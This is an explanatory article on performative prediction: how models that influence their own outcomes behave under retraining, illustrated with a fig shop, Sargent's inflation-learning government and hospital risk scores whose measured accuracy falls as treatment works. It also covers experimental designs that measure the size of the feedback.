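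The calculation assumes full retraining on enough data to eliminate noise. If the gain g is below 1, the ratio equals 1 − g(1−β) instead of β, and the builder has to solve for β. Noise matters more as the forecasts settle. If each retraining on fig sales has a typical error of 0.3 boxes, the estimate of β has a typical error of about 0.08 from the first two retrainings but about 0.7 from the fourth and fifth, because the forecast hardly moves by then. At the stable point the forecast doesn't move at all, so the ratio is zero divided by zero.

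Drift is a worse problem. Suppose regular customers want one more box in each round, so s is 10, then 11. The forecasts are now 10, 15 and 18.5, and the ratio is 3.5/5 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. Using 0.7 would put the stable point at about 27 instead of 22. Waiting doesn't help, because the ratio climbs towards 1 as the drift continues. Even a forecast with no influence gives a ratio of 1 if the outcome rises by the same amount every round. Hardt notes that when s or β varies over time, successive changes no longer isolate β unless the builder knows something about how they vary. The method would be most useful to people who need a model that discounts old data, but they probably have drift, which makes the method least reliable for them.

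### What a penalty on large forecasts can do

Although no gain can tame a β above 1, Hardt shows that a penalty can. *Regularisation* adds a cost for large forecasts to the loss, here δ times the squared forecast. Retraining then gives

new f = (s + βf)/(1+δ)

which converges whenever the size of β is below 1+δ. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts watch time and gives prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose β is 1.5 and two videos would get 10 and 20 minutes on their own merits. With δ = 3, the forecasts settle at 4 and 8. The ranking is right, and so is the ratio between the videos. The amounts are not, since people actually watch for 16 and 32 minutes. A platform that only has to rank videos may not mind, but a grocer who ordered stock this way would run out every day.

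The result depends on three assumptions: part of the outcome is independent of the model and stays constant, the response to the forecast is linear, and β is the same for every item. Hardt extends the analysis to some nonlinear responses. The assumption about β seems the most doubtful in practice. If one video has s = 10 and β = 1.5 while another has s = 12 and β = 0, the penalised forecasts settle at 4 and 3, so the less appealing video ranks first.

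Rescaling the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each retraining has a similar effect. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality. The ranking would eventually reflect quality, but the remaining gap might shrink by only a tenth each round, so it could take 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If each round's training text is 10% fresh human writing and 90% output from the latest model, the model's distance from human text shrinks by a tenth per round and falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier text and add that same mixture each round, roughly half the distance remains after 1,000 rounds. This calculation assumes that every model reproduces its training data perfectly, which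 no real model does, but it shows how keeping old data can preserve a model's past mistakes.

### External and self-caused change together

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse drift and feedback in one framework. In round t, a share w of the data comes from a source that doesn't respond to the model but may change over time, and the rest comes from people who do respond:

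Dₜ(θ) = (1−w)D(θ) + wPₜ

The unresponsive share weakens the feedback. If β is 1.2 among people who respond and a quarter of the data comes from elsewhere, the overall feedback strength is 0.9, and retraining converges instead of diverging. In the general condition, Lee and Zrnic replace ε with (1−w)ε, using the smallest w in any round.

But the unresponsive share can drift, and then the stable point moves. Lee and Zrnic compare the retrained model's loss in each round with the loss at that round's stable point. Summed over all rounds, the difference is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the total distance the stable point moves. Feedback can increase that distance. In the fig shop, when s rises by one box per round, the stable point rises by two. A fully retrained forecast is then two boxes too low in every round, compared with one without feedback. So a bias that persists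 through every retraining may come from ordinary drift that feedback has magnified.

Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit records from 30,000 people. They simulated applicants who adjust their details to get a better score, and a second group that never does. When they moved the second group's average at random in every round, retraining did better if that group's share of applicants shrank quickly. When they left the average alone, retraining did better if the share stayed large. The results fit the theory, but Lee and Zrnic wrote the rules for both groups themselves, so the test can't measure how strong feedback is among real borrowers.

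### Experiments that isolate the effect

To measure β while other things are changing, the builder has to vary the forecasts for reasons unrelated to demand. Different ways of doing this burden different people.

| What the builder does | Who bears the cost | What the experiment can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds forecasts from randomly chosen cases | People who go without a useful forecast | Effects that spread to people without forecasts |
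| Gives out forecasts at random | People who act on a wrong forecast | Opposite effects that cancel out |
| Introduces the model in stages | People in the places that wait | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Adds small random amounts to every forecast | Everyone, slightly | Effects of having a forecast at all, and jumps at distant cut-offs |

#### Withheld forecasts

If a chain withholds the fig forecast from some shops and those shops keep displays to a minimum, their sales directly measure the external part, 10 boxes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with medical risk scores. A random group of patients gets standard care without a score, and the hospital trains the next version of the score on their outcomes. Using patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough, because they differ from the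 other patients.

In one example, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If staff treat in proportion to the score, a score of 30% can be stable because it prompts a mild treatment that lowers the risk to 30%. Training on patients without scores would recover the untreated risk of 50%.

This harms the patients without scores. When a score guides the use of aspirin against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, patients without one face a higher risk because doctors target the treatment less accurately. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if the size of the group without scores is well chosen, total harm grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N, provided that risks change gradually and larger training sets improve the score at a typical rate. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large has 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person.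 Never updating the score, or updating it on treated patients, makes it inaccurate for everyone, so the harm grows in proportion to N. They conclude that having no group without scores can be the less ethical choice, which is plausible for a large health system but harder to defend in a small one.

#### Random forecasts

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go further and assign yes-or-no predictions by the toss of a coin, then compare the outcomes of the two groups. If a share p₀ of cases has the outcome after a "no" and p₁ after a "yes", they estimate that each group needs

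N = 3.84 × [2(p₀+p₁) − (p₀+p₁)²] / [2(p₀−p₁)²]

cases. For shares of 50% and 60%, that is about 190 cases per group. For 50% and 51%, it is about 19,200. These figures are too low for planning, because at that size the average test result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of tests takes roughly twice as many cases.

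The researchers found no public dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. With random samples of 100,000 from the men's section, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare.

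An experiment can show no difference even when forecasts affect outcomes. If a prediction of default makes some borrowers give up and others try harder, the experiment's two groups can have the same overall default rate. Where a wrong prediction does serious harm, as when palliative care depends on a coin toss, the experiment is unacceptable at any sample size.

#### Introduction in stages

A chain can give the fig model to some shops first and use the rest for comparison. Suppose the forecast in the first shops rises by 5 boxes and sales rise by 3.5, while sales in the waiting shops rise by 1. The difference in sales growth is 2.5, which divided by 5 gives β = 0.5. Hardt's ratio gave 0.7 from the same numbers. Comparing with the waiting shops removes that error because they have the same drift but don't use the forecast. The chain should choose the order at random, since managers who volunteer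 to go first may run different kinds of shop. This method causes delay, and its estimate is imprecise if the chain has few shops.

A pilot can also mislead about what happens at full scale. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. If only a few drivers avoid a predicted jam, the jam still happens and the prediction looks good, but if everyone avoids it, the prediction fails. Their worst case for learning is when the sample makes the predictions come true but the population makes them fail.

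Limits on the error after full release can be derived from the size of the pilot and the share of people in it who changed their behaviour. In a study of a model that assigns job seekers to training, based on German employment records, the limit grew as the programme reached more people. A model's builder can therefore reliably learn less about a population as the model changes it more. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

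A builder with only one site can alternate predictions over time instead. Gower-Winter and colleagues divide cases into two groups by the value of one input, predict "yes" for one group and "no" for the other, and swap the predictions after every block of, say, 1,000 cases. If the predictions make certain kinds of case more or less common, the mix of cases shifts within each block in a direction that depends on the predictions. External drift would follow that schedule only by coincidence. In simulations, the method detected strong feedback reliably and gave false alarms in at most 20% of runs.

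The method failed when breaks came faster than the blocks, or when one outcome was very rare. It also worked less well when an ordinary model handled some of the cases, because that model soon brought the system to a stable point where the data stopped changing. This is a reason to test for feedback early. As before, the test requires the builder to knowingly make some wrong predictions.

#### Small perturbations

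The gentlest method adds a little random noise to every forecast. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed it for a search engine where many models feed into one another and nobody can list all the routes by which feedback might travel. Because the noise is unrelated to everything else, any link between today's noise and tomorrow's predictions must be feedback. For the figs, the grocer can relate the noise to sales in the same way:

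estimate of β = covariance of sales and noise / variance of noise.

The estimate's typical error is σ/(σᵥ√n), where σ is the unexplained scatter in sales, σᵥ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the forecast, and n is the number of observations. If the unexplained scatter in fig sales is 3 boxes and the grocer randomly moves each day's forecast up or down by one box, it takes 900 days to reduce the typical error to 0.1. A chain with 900 shops could reach the same error in one day. Subtracting the part of the outcome that the builder can already predict reduces σ, so the test needs fewer observations.

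*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that more noise gives a better measurement of feedback but worse forecasts. In the fig shop, moving the forecast by one box changes the error by half a box, because sales move half as far as the forecast, and this raises the average squared error by about 3%. Moving it by three boxes raises the average squared error by 25% but cuts the observations needed from 900 to 100. The total added squared error is the same in both cases, so larger noise lets the grocer reach a given precision sooner without adding more error overall.

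Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 50,000 records from the logs of a working search system, to which they added simulated feedback. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the feedback broke one of its assumptions. The test doesn't show how often real systems have feedback large enough to detect.

Small changes to a model's coefficients can also guide it towards the performatively optimal point. Lee and Zrnic apply one slightly altered model to half of the population and its mirror image to the other half, then move the coefficients towards whichever version has the lower loss. When the loss is only weakly bowl-shaped, their upper bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, so the method suits small models best.

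### When people adapt to forecasts that never change

All of these tests can miss effects that build up slowly. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied such an effect by letting participants take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had decided.

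In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI always predicted "both boxes" for some people and always predicted "only Box B" for the others. Although the predictions never adapted, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the people who were always predicted to take both boxes. They found Box B empty every time, and by the last round only 30.6% of them still took only that box.

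Part of this is people learning how to earn money, since the prediction decided what was in the box and anyone who took only an empty box earned nothing. The study therefore doesn't show that people generally do what an AI predicts, but it shows that accuracy can rise by 8.5 percentage points without any improvement in the model. A builder who had retrained the model during those five rounds might have credited the retraining for the increase.

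Hardt's ratio would have shown no effect here because the forecasts never changed. A single round of random predictions would also have missed the gradual adaptation. Because some participants changed their choice just because they believed a prediction existed, small changes to the forecast can't measure the whole effect. To measure it, the builder needs a comparison group that knows it receives no forecast, and has to follow that group for as long as people are still adapting.

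## Worked example: a government that keeps re-estimating its model of inflation

A government that sets inflation policy has no comparison group, because everyone lives under the same policy. It can learn only from the country's own history, which its earlier policies helped to produce. In the 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*, the economist Thomas Sargent asked what happens when such a government discounts old data, acts on its latest estimates and uses a model that omits its own effect on people's expectations. The book's model economy is simple enough to write down in full, so readers can compare the government's beliefs with the truth at every step.

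### Inflation, unemployment and expectations

The *Phillips curve* is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found one in US data in 1960. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, a lecture from an online teaching project in economics, recounts how they taught that a government could use the curve to buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. (They also warned that it might shift in the longer run.) In Sargent's model, only inflation that people did not expect has this effect:

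unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + noise

The 5% is the *natural rate* of unemployment, which is the average unemployment rate when people forecast inflation correctly. The government picks a target for inflation, and actual inflation is the target plus some noise. The public knows how the government picks the target, so it expects inflation to equal it. Unemployment therefore averages 5% whatever the target is.

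The government wants to keep the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment small. Ignoring noise, that sum is 25 with zero inflation and 50 with 5% inflation. Zero inflation is better, and economists call it the *Ramsey* outcome. To reach it, a government that knows the true model has to commit to zero inflation in advance. If people expected zero inflation, the government could cut unemployment to 2.5% and the sum to 12.5 by raising inflation to 2.5%, and the public can foresee that temptation. It disappears only when people already expect 5% inflation, because the harm from slightly more inflation then equals the benefit from lower unemployment. This is the *Nash* outcome, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977.

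### Beliefs that fit their own data

Sargent's government doesn't know the true model. In the simplest version, it leaves expectations out and fits a straight line,

unemployment = a + b × inflation,

and then chooses the target that minimises the sum of squares according to that line, which is −ab/(1+b²). Suppose it believes that unemployment is 10 minus inflation. The best target is then 5.

The data that follow will support this belief. Inflation now differs from 5% only because of noise. Nobody expects the noise, so each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The data scatter around a line with a slope of −1 through 5% inflation and 5% unemployment, which is the line the government started with.

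A *self-confirming equilibrium* is a set of beliefs that fits all the data those beliefs produce but may be wrong about policies that nobody tries. Sargent and Williams show in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* that in this model it leads to the same 5% inflation as the Nash outcome, although the cause is the government's wrong model and not a lack of commitment. The equilibrium is also stable. The government's estimated line implies that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment. That would be true for one period if zero inflation took people by surprise. Under a lasting target of zero, unemployment would average 5%, but the government cannot learn this however many years of data it has at 5% inflation.

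Starting from a better policy doesn't help if the government fully retrains its model on the latest data. With a target of zero, the data follow the line 5 minus inflation, so the government raises its target to 2.5. The line then becomes 7.5 minus inflation, and the next targets are 3.75 and 4.4. Each new target is halfway between the previous one and 5, just as the fig forecasts moved half of the remaining distance to their stable point each time.

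### One round of learning

In each period, the following happens:

1. The government takes its latest estimate of the line and assumes that it will hold forever.
2. It sets the inflation target that looks best under that assumption, and the public expects this target.
3. Noise moves actual inflation away from the target, and the surprise and some further noise determine unemployment.
4. The government adds the new record and updates its estimate by recursive least squares.

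Suppose the inflation target is 5%, inflation comes out at 5.3% and unemployment at 4.8%. The line predicted 4.7% unemployment. With λ = 0.975 and a memory typical of the self-confirming equilibrium, this small error changes the slope from −1 to about −0.992 and the constant from 10 to about 9.96, so the next target is 4.98%.

Steps 1 and 4 are inconsistent. The government discounts old data because it suspects that the relation drifts, but whenever it chooses a target, it acts as if its current estimate were permanent. Many real forecasters do the same.

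QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* simulates a version in which the regression also includes inflation and unemployment from the previous two periods. Natural unemployment is 5%, both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each run starts at the self-confirming equilibrium and lasts 1,000 periods. When the government weights all data equally, inflation stays close to 5%. With λ = 0.975, a memory of 40 periods, inflation soon drops almost to zero, stays low for a long time, climbs slowly and drops again. It averages 1.41% and is below 2% in 77% of periods. Economists call these drops *escapes*, and no large shock sets them off.

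The two runs differ in the government's initial confidence as well as in λ. In the run with equal weights, the government started as confident as if it had already seen 5,000 periods of data from the equilibrium, compared with 300 in the other run. QuantEcon notes that even equal weighting can produce escapes if the government starts with less confidence. But the gain keeps shrinking under equal weighting, so escapes eventually stop, while they continue to occur under a constant gain.

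### How an escape starts and ends

An escape begins when shocks happen to offset each other. Suppose inflation comes out 0.3 points above target in a period when another shock raises unemployment by 0.3 points. That shock cancels the effect of the surprise inflation on unemployment, so the government sees inflation rise while unemployment stays at 5%. A run of such coincidences flattens the estimated line. The government concludes that inflation reduces unemployment less than it had thought, and it lowers the target a little.

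The lower target then produces much stronger evidence than the coincidences did. People expect the cut, so inflation falls while unemployment still averages 5%. Suppose the target was 5 for a long time and is now 4, and the periods since the cut carry a twentieth of the weight in the government's data. The slope of the best-fitting line is about −0.65 instead of −1, and the best target according to that line is 3.8. The next cut flattens the line further. Once periods with a target of 5 and periods with a target of zero each carry half the weight, the slope is about −0.01 and the best target is below 0.1.

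In the version with lags, the sum of the estimated weights on present and past inflation rises from −1 towards 0. When the sum is 0, the government believes that lasting inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment, though it may still believe in a brief effect. A patient government then wants inflation near zero. In QuantEcon's simulations, governments that cared less about the future kept inflation somewhat higher during periods of low inflation.

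The new belief fades because it depends on the contrast between high and low inflation, and the government is discounting the high-inflation records. While the target stays near zero, inflation again varies only by surprise, and the slope estimated from those records alone is −1. The old records remain influential for a long time because they lie so far from the new ones. In the two-coefficient version with λ = 0.975, the slope would take about 220 periods to return to −0.5 if the target stayed at zero. By then, the high-inflation records would have only about 0.4% of the weight. As the slope recovers, the government sees a trade-off again and raises its target.

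A government that holds its target steady produces none of the variation in expected inflation that it needs to learn the truth, until chance makes it change the target. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* calls this an experimentation trap. Similarly, good temperature control in the cold store removed the variation that the controller needed for its estimates.

### Why the route is predictable

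Chance could just as easily make the estimated line steeper, and then the government would raise its target. People would expect this change too, so it would raise inflation without changing average unemployment. If a twentieth of the weight comes from periods with a target of 6 and the rest from periods with a target of 5, the slope is again about −0.65 and the best target is 3.8. The government therefore tends to reverse a rise in its target, whereas it follows a cut with further cuts.

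QuantEcon measured the difference by assuming long runs of equal-sized shocks to inflation and unemployment. When the two shocks always had the same sign, the estimates reached a point where the target was close to zero within about a third of a memory length. When the shocks always had opposite signs, the estimates moved towards higher inflation at the same initial speed but took 8.6 memory lengths to go equally far. Old records cause this asymmetry. When the calculation replaced the government's record of past variation in inflation with the variation its latest policy would produce, the estimates reached the high-inflation side first. Discounting old data lets an escape begin, but the escape speeds up because the government's estimates still give weight to data from the previous policy.

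Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, derived one equation for the pull back to the self-confirming equilibrium and another for the route away from it. Many different sequences of shocks could push the estimates far from the equilibrium, but some need much less unusual luck than others. As the memory gets longer, an escape requires a longer run of luck, and the easiest route becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the rest. An escape can therefore look planned even though chance decides when it starts. (Noah Williams later corrected part of the calculation for versions with lags. The two-coefficient results are unaffected.)

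Escapes are common with the memory lengths in these simulations, although the theory describes very long memories, for which they are rare. For each λ, QuantEcon ran the two-coefficient version 400 times from the equilibrium and recorded when the estimates had moved a set distance from it. In every run, the target was below 1% at that point.

| λ | Memory length in periods | Average periods until the first escape |
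|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 174 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 406 |

The first escape comes after one and a half to two memory lengths on average. In a run of 20,000 periods with λ = 0.98, the target was above 4% only a tenth of the time, so this government seldom returned fully to the equilibrium before escaping again.

### A better result from a wrong model

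Forgetting improves the outcome here because it lowers inflation without changing average unemployment, which stays at 5%. However, the government never learns why its policy works, because its model still leaves out expectations. Cho and colleagues point out that during an escape the government overstates the truth. In the two-coefficient version of the model, it comes to believe that inflation has no effect on unemployment, when surprise inflation does affect it.

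The improvement is also temporary, because the forces that end an escape are always present. Sargent did not recommend the method for this reason. He hoped instead that governments had learned the correct theory and found ways to commit themselves to low inflation.

Discounting old data can also lead to worse outcomes. Sargent, Williams and Zha (2006), in *The Conquest of South American Inflation*, studied five countries in which governments printed money to cover their deficits. In their model, the public, rather than the government, discounts old data by updating its expectation of inflation with a constant gain. If a few shocks push expected inflation above a threshold, an escape begins in which expected and actual inflation drive each other up into hyperinflation until a reform stops them.

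The result also depends on which coefficients the government believes are drifting. Using a single λ assumes a particular pattern of drift. QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* shows that if the government believes the slope drifts somewhat less than a single λ implies, the self-confirming equilibrium can become unstable. Inflation then cycles between high and low even without unusual shocks. A builder who gives each coefficient its own forgetting factor could cause such a cycle if people respond to the model's output.

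### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy is an unreliable guide to the effects of another, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes their behaviour, which in turn changes the relation that the government estimated.

Sargent's government makes this mistake. While it aims for 5% inflation, the line "10 minus inflation" forecasts unemployment as well as any line could. If it switches to zero and people know it, the line becomes "5 minus inflation", and the old line's forecast of 10% unemployment is five points too high. The old line's accuracy under the old policy did not reveal this problem. Lucas stressed that the good forecasting record of the models of the time was no evidence that they could evaluate new policies.

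Lucas also noticed that forecasters kept adjusting the constants in their equations, but did not explain the drift. Sargent took it as a clue that the government's beliefs, and therefore its policy, had been changing. Lucas's critique matters less in a self-confirming equilibrium, because a government that never changes policy never discovers its mistake. Oddly, in the simulations, a government that ignores the critique and keeps re-estimating can end up with lower inflation than one that understands the economy perfectly but can't commit to a policy.

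### Fitting the model to American inflation

US inflation rose from the late 1960s through the 1970s and fell quickly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker headed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Sargent argues that policymakers kept re-estimating a Phillips curve without expectations until the new estimates led them to lower inflation. Early attempts to fit such a model failed. The versions fitted by Heetaik Chung in 1990 and Sargent in 1999 implied that the government should have cut inflation much sooner than the Federal Reserve did.

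Sargent, Williams and Zha (2004), in *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, did much better with monthly data from 1960 to 2003. They used the inflation that the government chose to estimate how fast it thought each coefficient was drifting, rather than fixing these speeds. They compared the result with two purely statistical models, one that forecast from one month of past data and one that used 13 months. The table gives root mean squared errors for inflation in percentage points.

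| Forecast horizon | Learning government | Statistical model, 1 month of data | Statistical model, 13 months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Two years | 1.93 | 2.39 | 2.09 |
| Four years | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.43 |

All three models used coefficients estimated from the whole period, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The learning model also had 42 adjustable parameters just for the government's initial uncertainty and its beliefs about drift, but it still did better on measures that penalise extra parameters.

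According to the estimates, shocks in the early 1970s convinced the government that reducing inflation would eliminate many jobs, but it had nearly abandoned that belief by the early 1980s. Sargent and colleagues then simulated the same shocks while holding the government's beliefs fixed at different dates. With its beliefs from January 1964, the country would have avoided much of the inflation of the 1970s. With its beliefs from December 1973, inflation would have stayed around 10%. With its beliefs from October 1979, just as Volcker's disinflation began, inflation would have fallen to 5% by 1986 and then tended to rise again. In this account, inflation stayed down after the initial cut because the government kept updating its beliefs.

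The US data fit a government that learns and forgets quickly, but the estimates give little support to the escapes that stand out in the simulations. Sargent and colleagues found that surprise inflation had almost no effect on unemployment. The self-confirming inflation rate was therefore only 2.24%, compared with an assumed ideal of 2%, and moves between two such similar rates can't explain a rise to 10%. They attributed the episode mainly to the short-term effects of shocks on the government's beliefs, rather than to escapes.

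### Objections and rival accounts

The model fits the history of inflation only if the government forgets old data very quickly. When Sargent and colleagues cut the assumed drift to a hundredth of its estimated size, the model missed the rise and fall of inflation completely. Giorgio Primiceri, Christopher Sims and later Sargent himself objected that no real central bank changes its beliefs so sharply from month to month, and that the model's government forecast unemployment badly.

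According to QuantEcon's lecture on priors, Carboni and Ellison answered this objection in 2009 by requiring the government's beliefs to reproduce the unemployment forecasts in Federal Reserve staff's internal reports. The estimated drift shrank by orders of magnitude and the wild swings disappeared, but changing beliefs still explained the broad rise and fall of inflation. The fast forgetting had mainly served to match short-term fluctuations. This seems to be the most convincing version of the learning account because it tests the beliefs against the staff's recorded expectations as well as the policy that the beliefs are meant to explain.

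The main rival account is that policymakers learned better theory. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that any trade-off between inflation and unemployment was temporary, and on this view their ideas gradually spread from universities to the Federal Reserve. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, used narrative evidence to argue that policy changed largely because policymakers' beliefs about how the economy works changed. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, for example, policymakers stimulated the economy because they were convinced unemployment was above its sustainable level.

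This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because both accounts say that beliefs changed but disagree about what changed them. Sargent and colleagues cite Romer and Romer in support of their assumption that the Federal Reserve worked with a simple Phillips curve. Another learning account, Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, attributes the high inflation to policymakers who underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. Sargent's book deliberately leaves out supply shocks such as the jumps in oil prices in 1973 and 1979. Sims pointed out to Sargent and colleagues that none of the learning papers they discussed measured how probable its explanation was compared with the others.

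### The inflation of the 2020s

US consumer price inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. It fell to 2.3% in April 2025 but had risen to 3.7% by September 2026. The Federal Reserve waited until 2022 to raise interest rates, more than a year after inflation began to rise. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces a 2025 explanation by Sargent and Williams, in which the central bank's earlier success misled it.

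If a central bank reacts promptly whenever inflation rises, the data show inflation fading quickly and hardly responding to how busy the economy is. A bank that estimates its model from those data may conclude that inflation fades by itself and that forcing it down would do a lot of economic damage. That conclusion fits the data only as long as the bank keeps reacting promptly, so it is another self-confirming belief. A bank that follows this model will wait when a large shock arrives.

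In QuantEcon's version, an artificial central bank re-estimates its model every quarter with a gain of 0.03, which gives it a memory of about eight years. Its recommended interest rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate from 1991 to 2025. This overstates the model's fit, because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and includes a penalty for moving away from it. Comparing the bank with one that stops updating its estimates is more informative. If the bank had kept its estimates from early 2000, when inflation looked more persistent, it would have raised its rate well above 4% before the Federal Reserve changed its own.

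That comparison depends on the modellers' choice to switch off learning in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data were so extreme. The simulated central bank therefore still held its 2019 beliefs when prices surged, and could not have revised them sooner. Sargent and Williams also found that the Federal Reserve's early estimates overstated the economy's spare capacity, which would have encouraged waiting under almost any model. They acknowledge that government borrowing and spending may have driven the inflation, in which case the central bank's beliefs would matter much less.

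## Retraining and monitoring when people act on the forecasts

A central bank that always reacts promptly to inflation can come to believe that inflation fades by itself. A hospital can make the same mistake about its patients if staff treat everyone a risk model flags and the treatment works, because few of the flagged patients in its records will have got worse.

### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

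When a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment, as would 18 of the 900 it doesn't flag. Before staff had the model, no patients received preventive treatment. Now staff treat all 100 flagged patients, which prevents 50 of the 60 deteriorations.

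| | Before the hospital used the model | With warnings and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorated | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 77% | 36% |
| AUROC (how well the model ranks patients) | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The model is the same in both columns, but its measured accuracy is much lower in the second, where 50 fewer patients deteriorated. The second column would look the same if nobody had treated the patients and the model had stopped working on a healthier group.

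Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They marked a chosen share of the untreated patients whom the model had flagged as treated, then erased each bad outcome in that group with a chosen probability, to imitate successful treatment. As both settings rose towards 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards, in this case because the patients who still had bad outcomes were mostly those with low scores. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many warnings are correct, fell from 0.36 to 0.00. Few hospitals will come near that extreme, where staff act on every warning and treatment always works, but the measured accuracy starts to fall well before it.

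Common advice on maintaining models doesn't allow for this. Among other safeguards, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend monitoring a model's performance and updating it when performance drops. That is sound advice if the patients or the hospital's practices have changed for other reasons. Here, measured performance would drop because the treatment works, and the hospital would respond by retraining the model on treated patients.

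### What the next model learns

A model retrained on the second column estimates that patients with these warning signs have a 10% risk, which is correct for patients who get the treatment. But if the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more, the new model flags none of the 100, nobody treats them, and 60 deteriorate. The next model, retrained on those records, estimates the risk at 60%, and the warnings return.

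How often the warnings disappear depends on how the hospital weights its old records. The table assumes that the hospital retrains the model once a year, starting from one year of records without treatment.

| Records used for retraining | Estimated risk after one year of treatment | First year without warnings | Later years without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 10% | Year 2 | Every second year |
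| All years, with weights halving each year | 27% | Year 3 | Every third year |
| All years equally | 35% | Year 6 | Every fifth year |

Each year without warnings leads to 50 preventable deteriorations. In practice, doctors would notice some of these patients without a model, so the swings would be smaller. Still, discounting old data faster makes the problem worse, because the oldest records are the ones that show the untreated risk. The same discounting would have helped if something other than the forecasts had caused the change.

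Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated several such loops with records from 130,000 admissions to intensive care at two US institutions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within five days of admission. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If it started at 80%, for example, it would fall to between 73% and 49%, and false alarms among 900 survivors would rise from 180 to between 245 and 460.

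The other two simulations involved two models. In one, the hospital used a model of kidney injury for a while and then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, explains that preventing one complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the link between early signs and death changes in the records. In the other simulation, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that tracks only the effects of the model it is retraining would therefore miss part of the problem. The size of these losses depends on how strongly the simulated predictions changed care, so a particular hospital can't use them to estimate its own losses.

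Scotland's national SPARRA score predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built the fourth version from records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could see the third version's scores throughout that period. If a condition had led to a high score and doctors had responded with successful care, the condition would look less dangerous in the new training data. Replacing the third version with the fourth could then take care away from the people the third version had been helping.

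Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. This slightly reduces accuracy but avoids underestimating a risk that the old score had helped to control. But a person's score then can't fall below the old estimate, even if the risk has gone down, for example because of a new drug. They also tested a model trained once, with data up to May 2014, and found no significant loss of accuracy in predictions made up to three years later, as long as it received up-to-date patient details. Where a fixed model stays this accurate, a hospital can put off retraining while it works out which records it can trust.

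### When accuracy holds up because patients do worse

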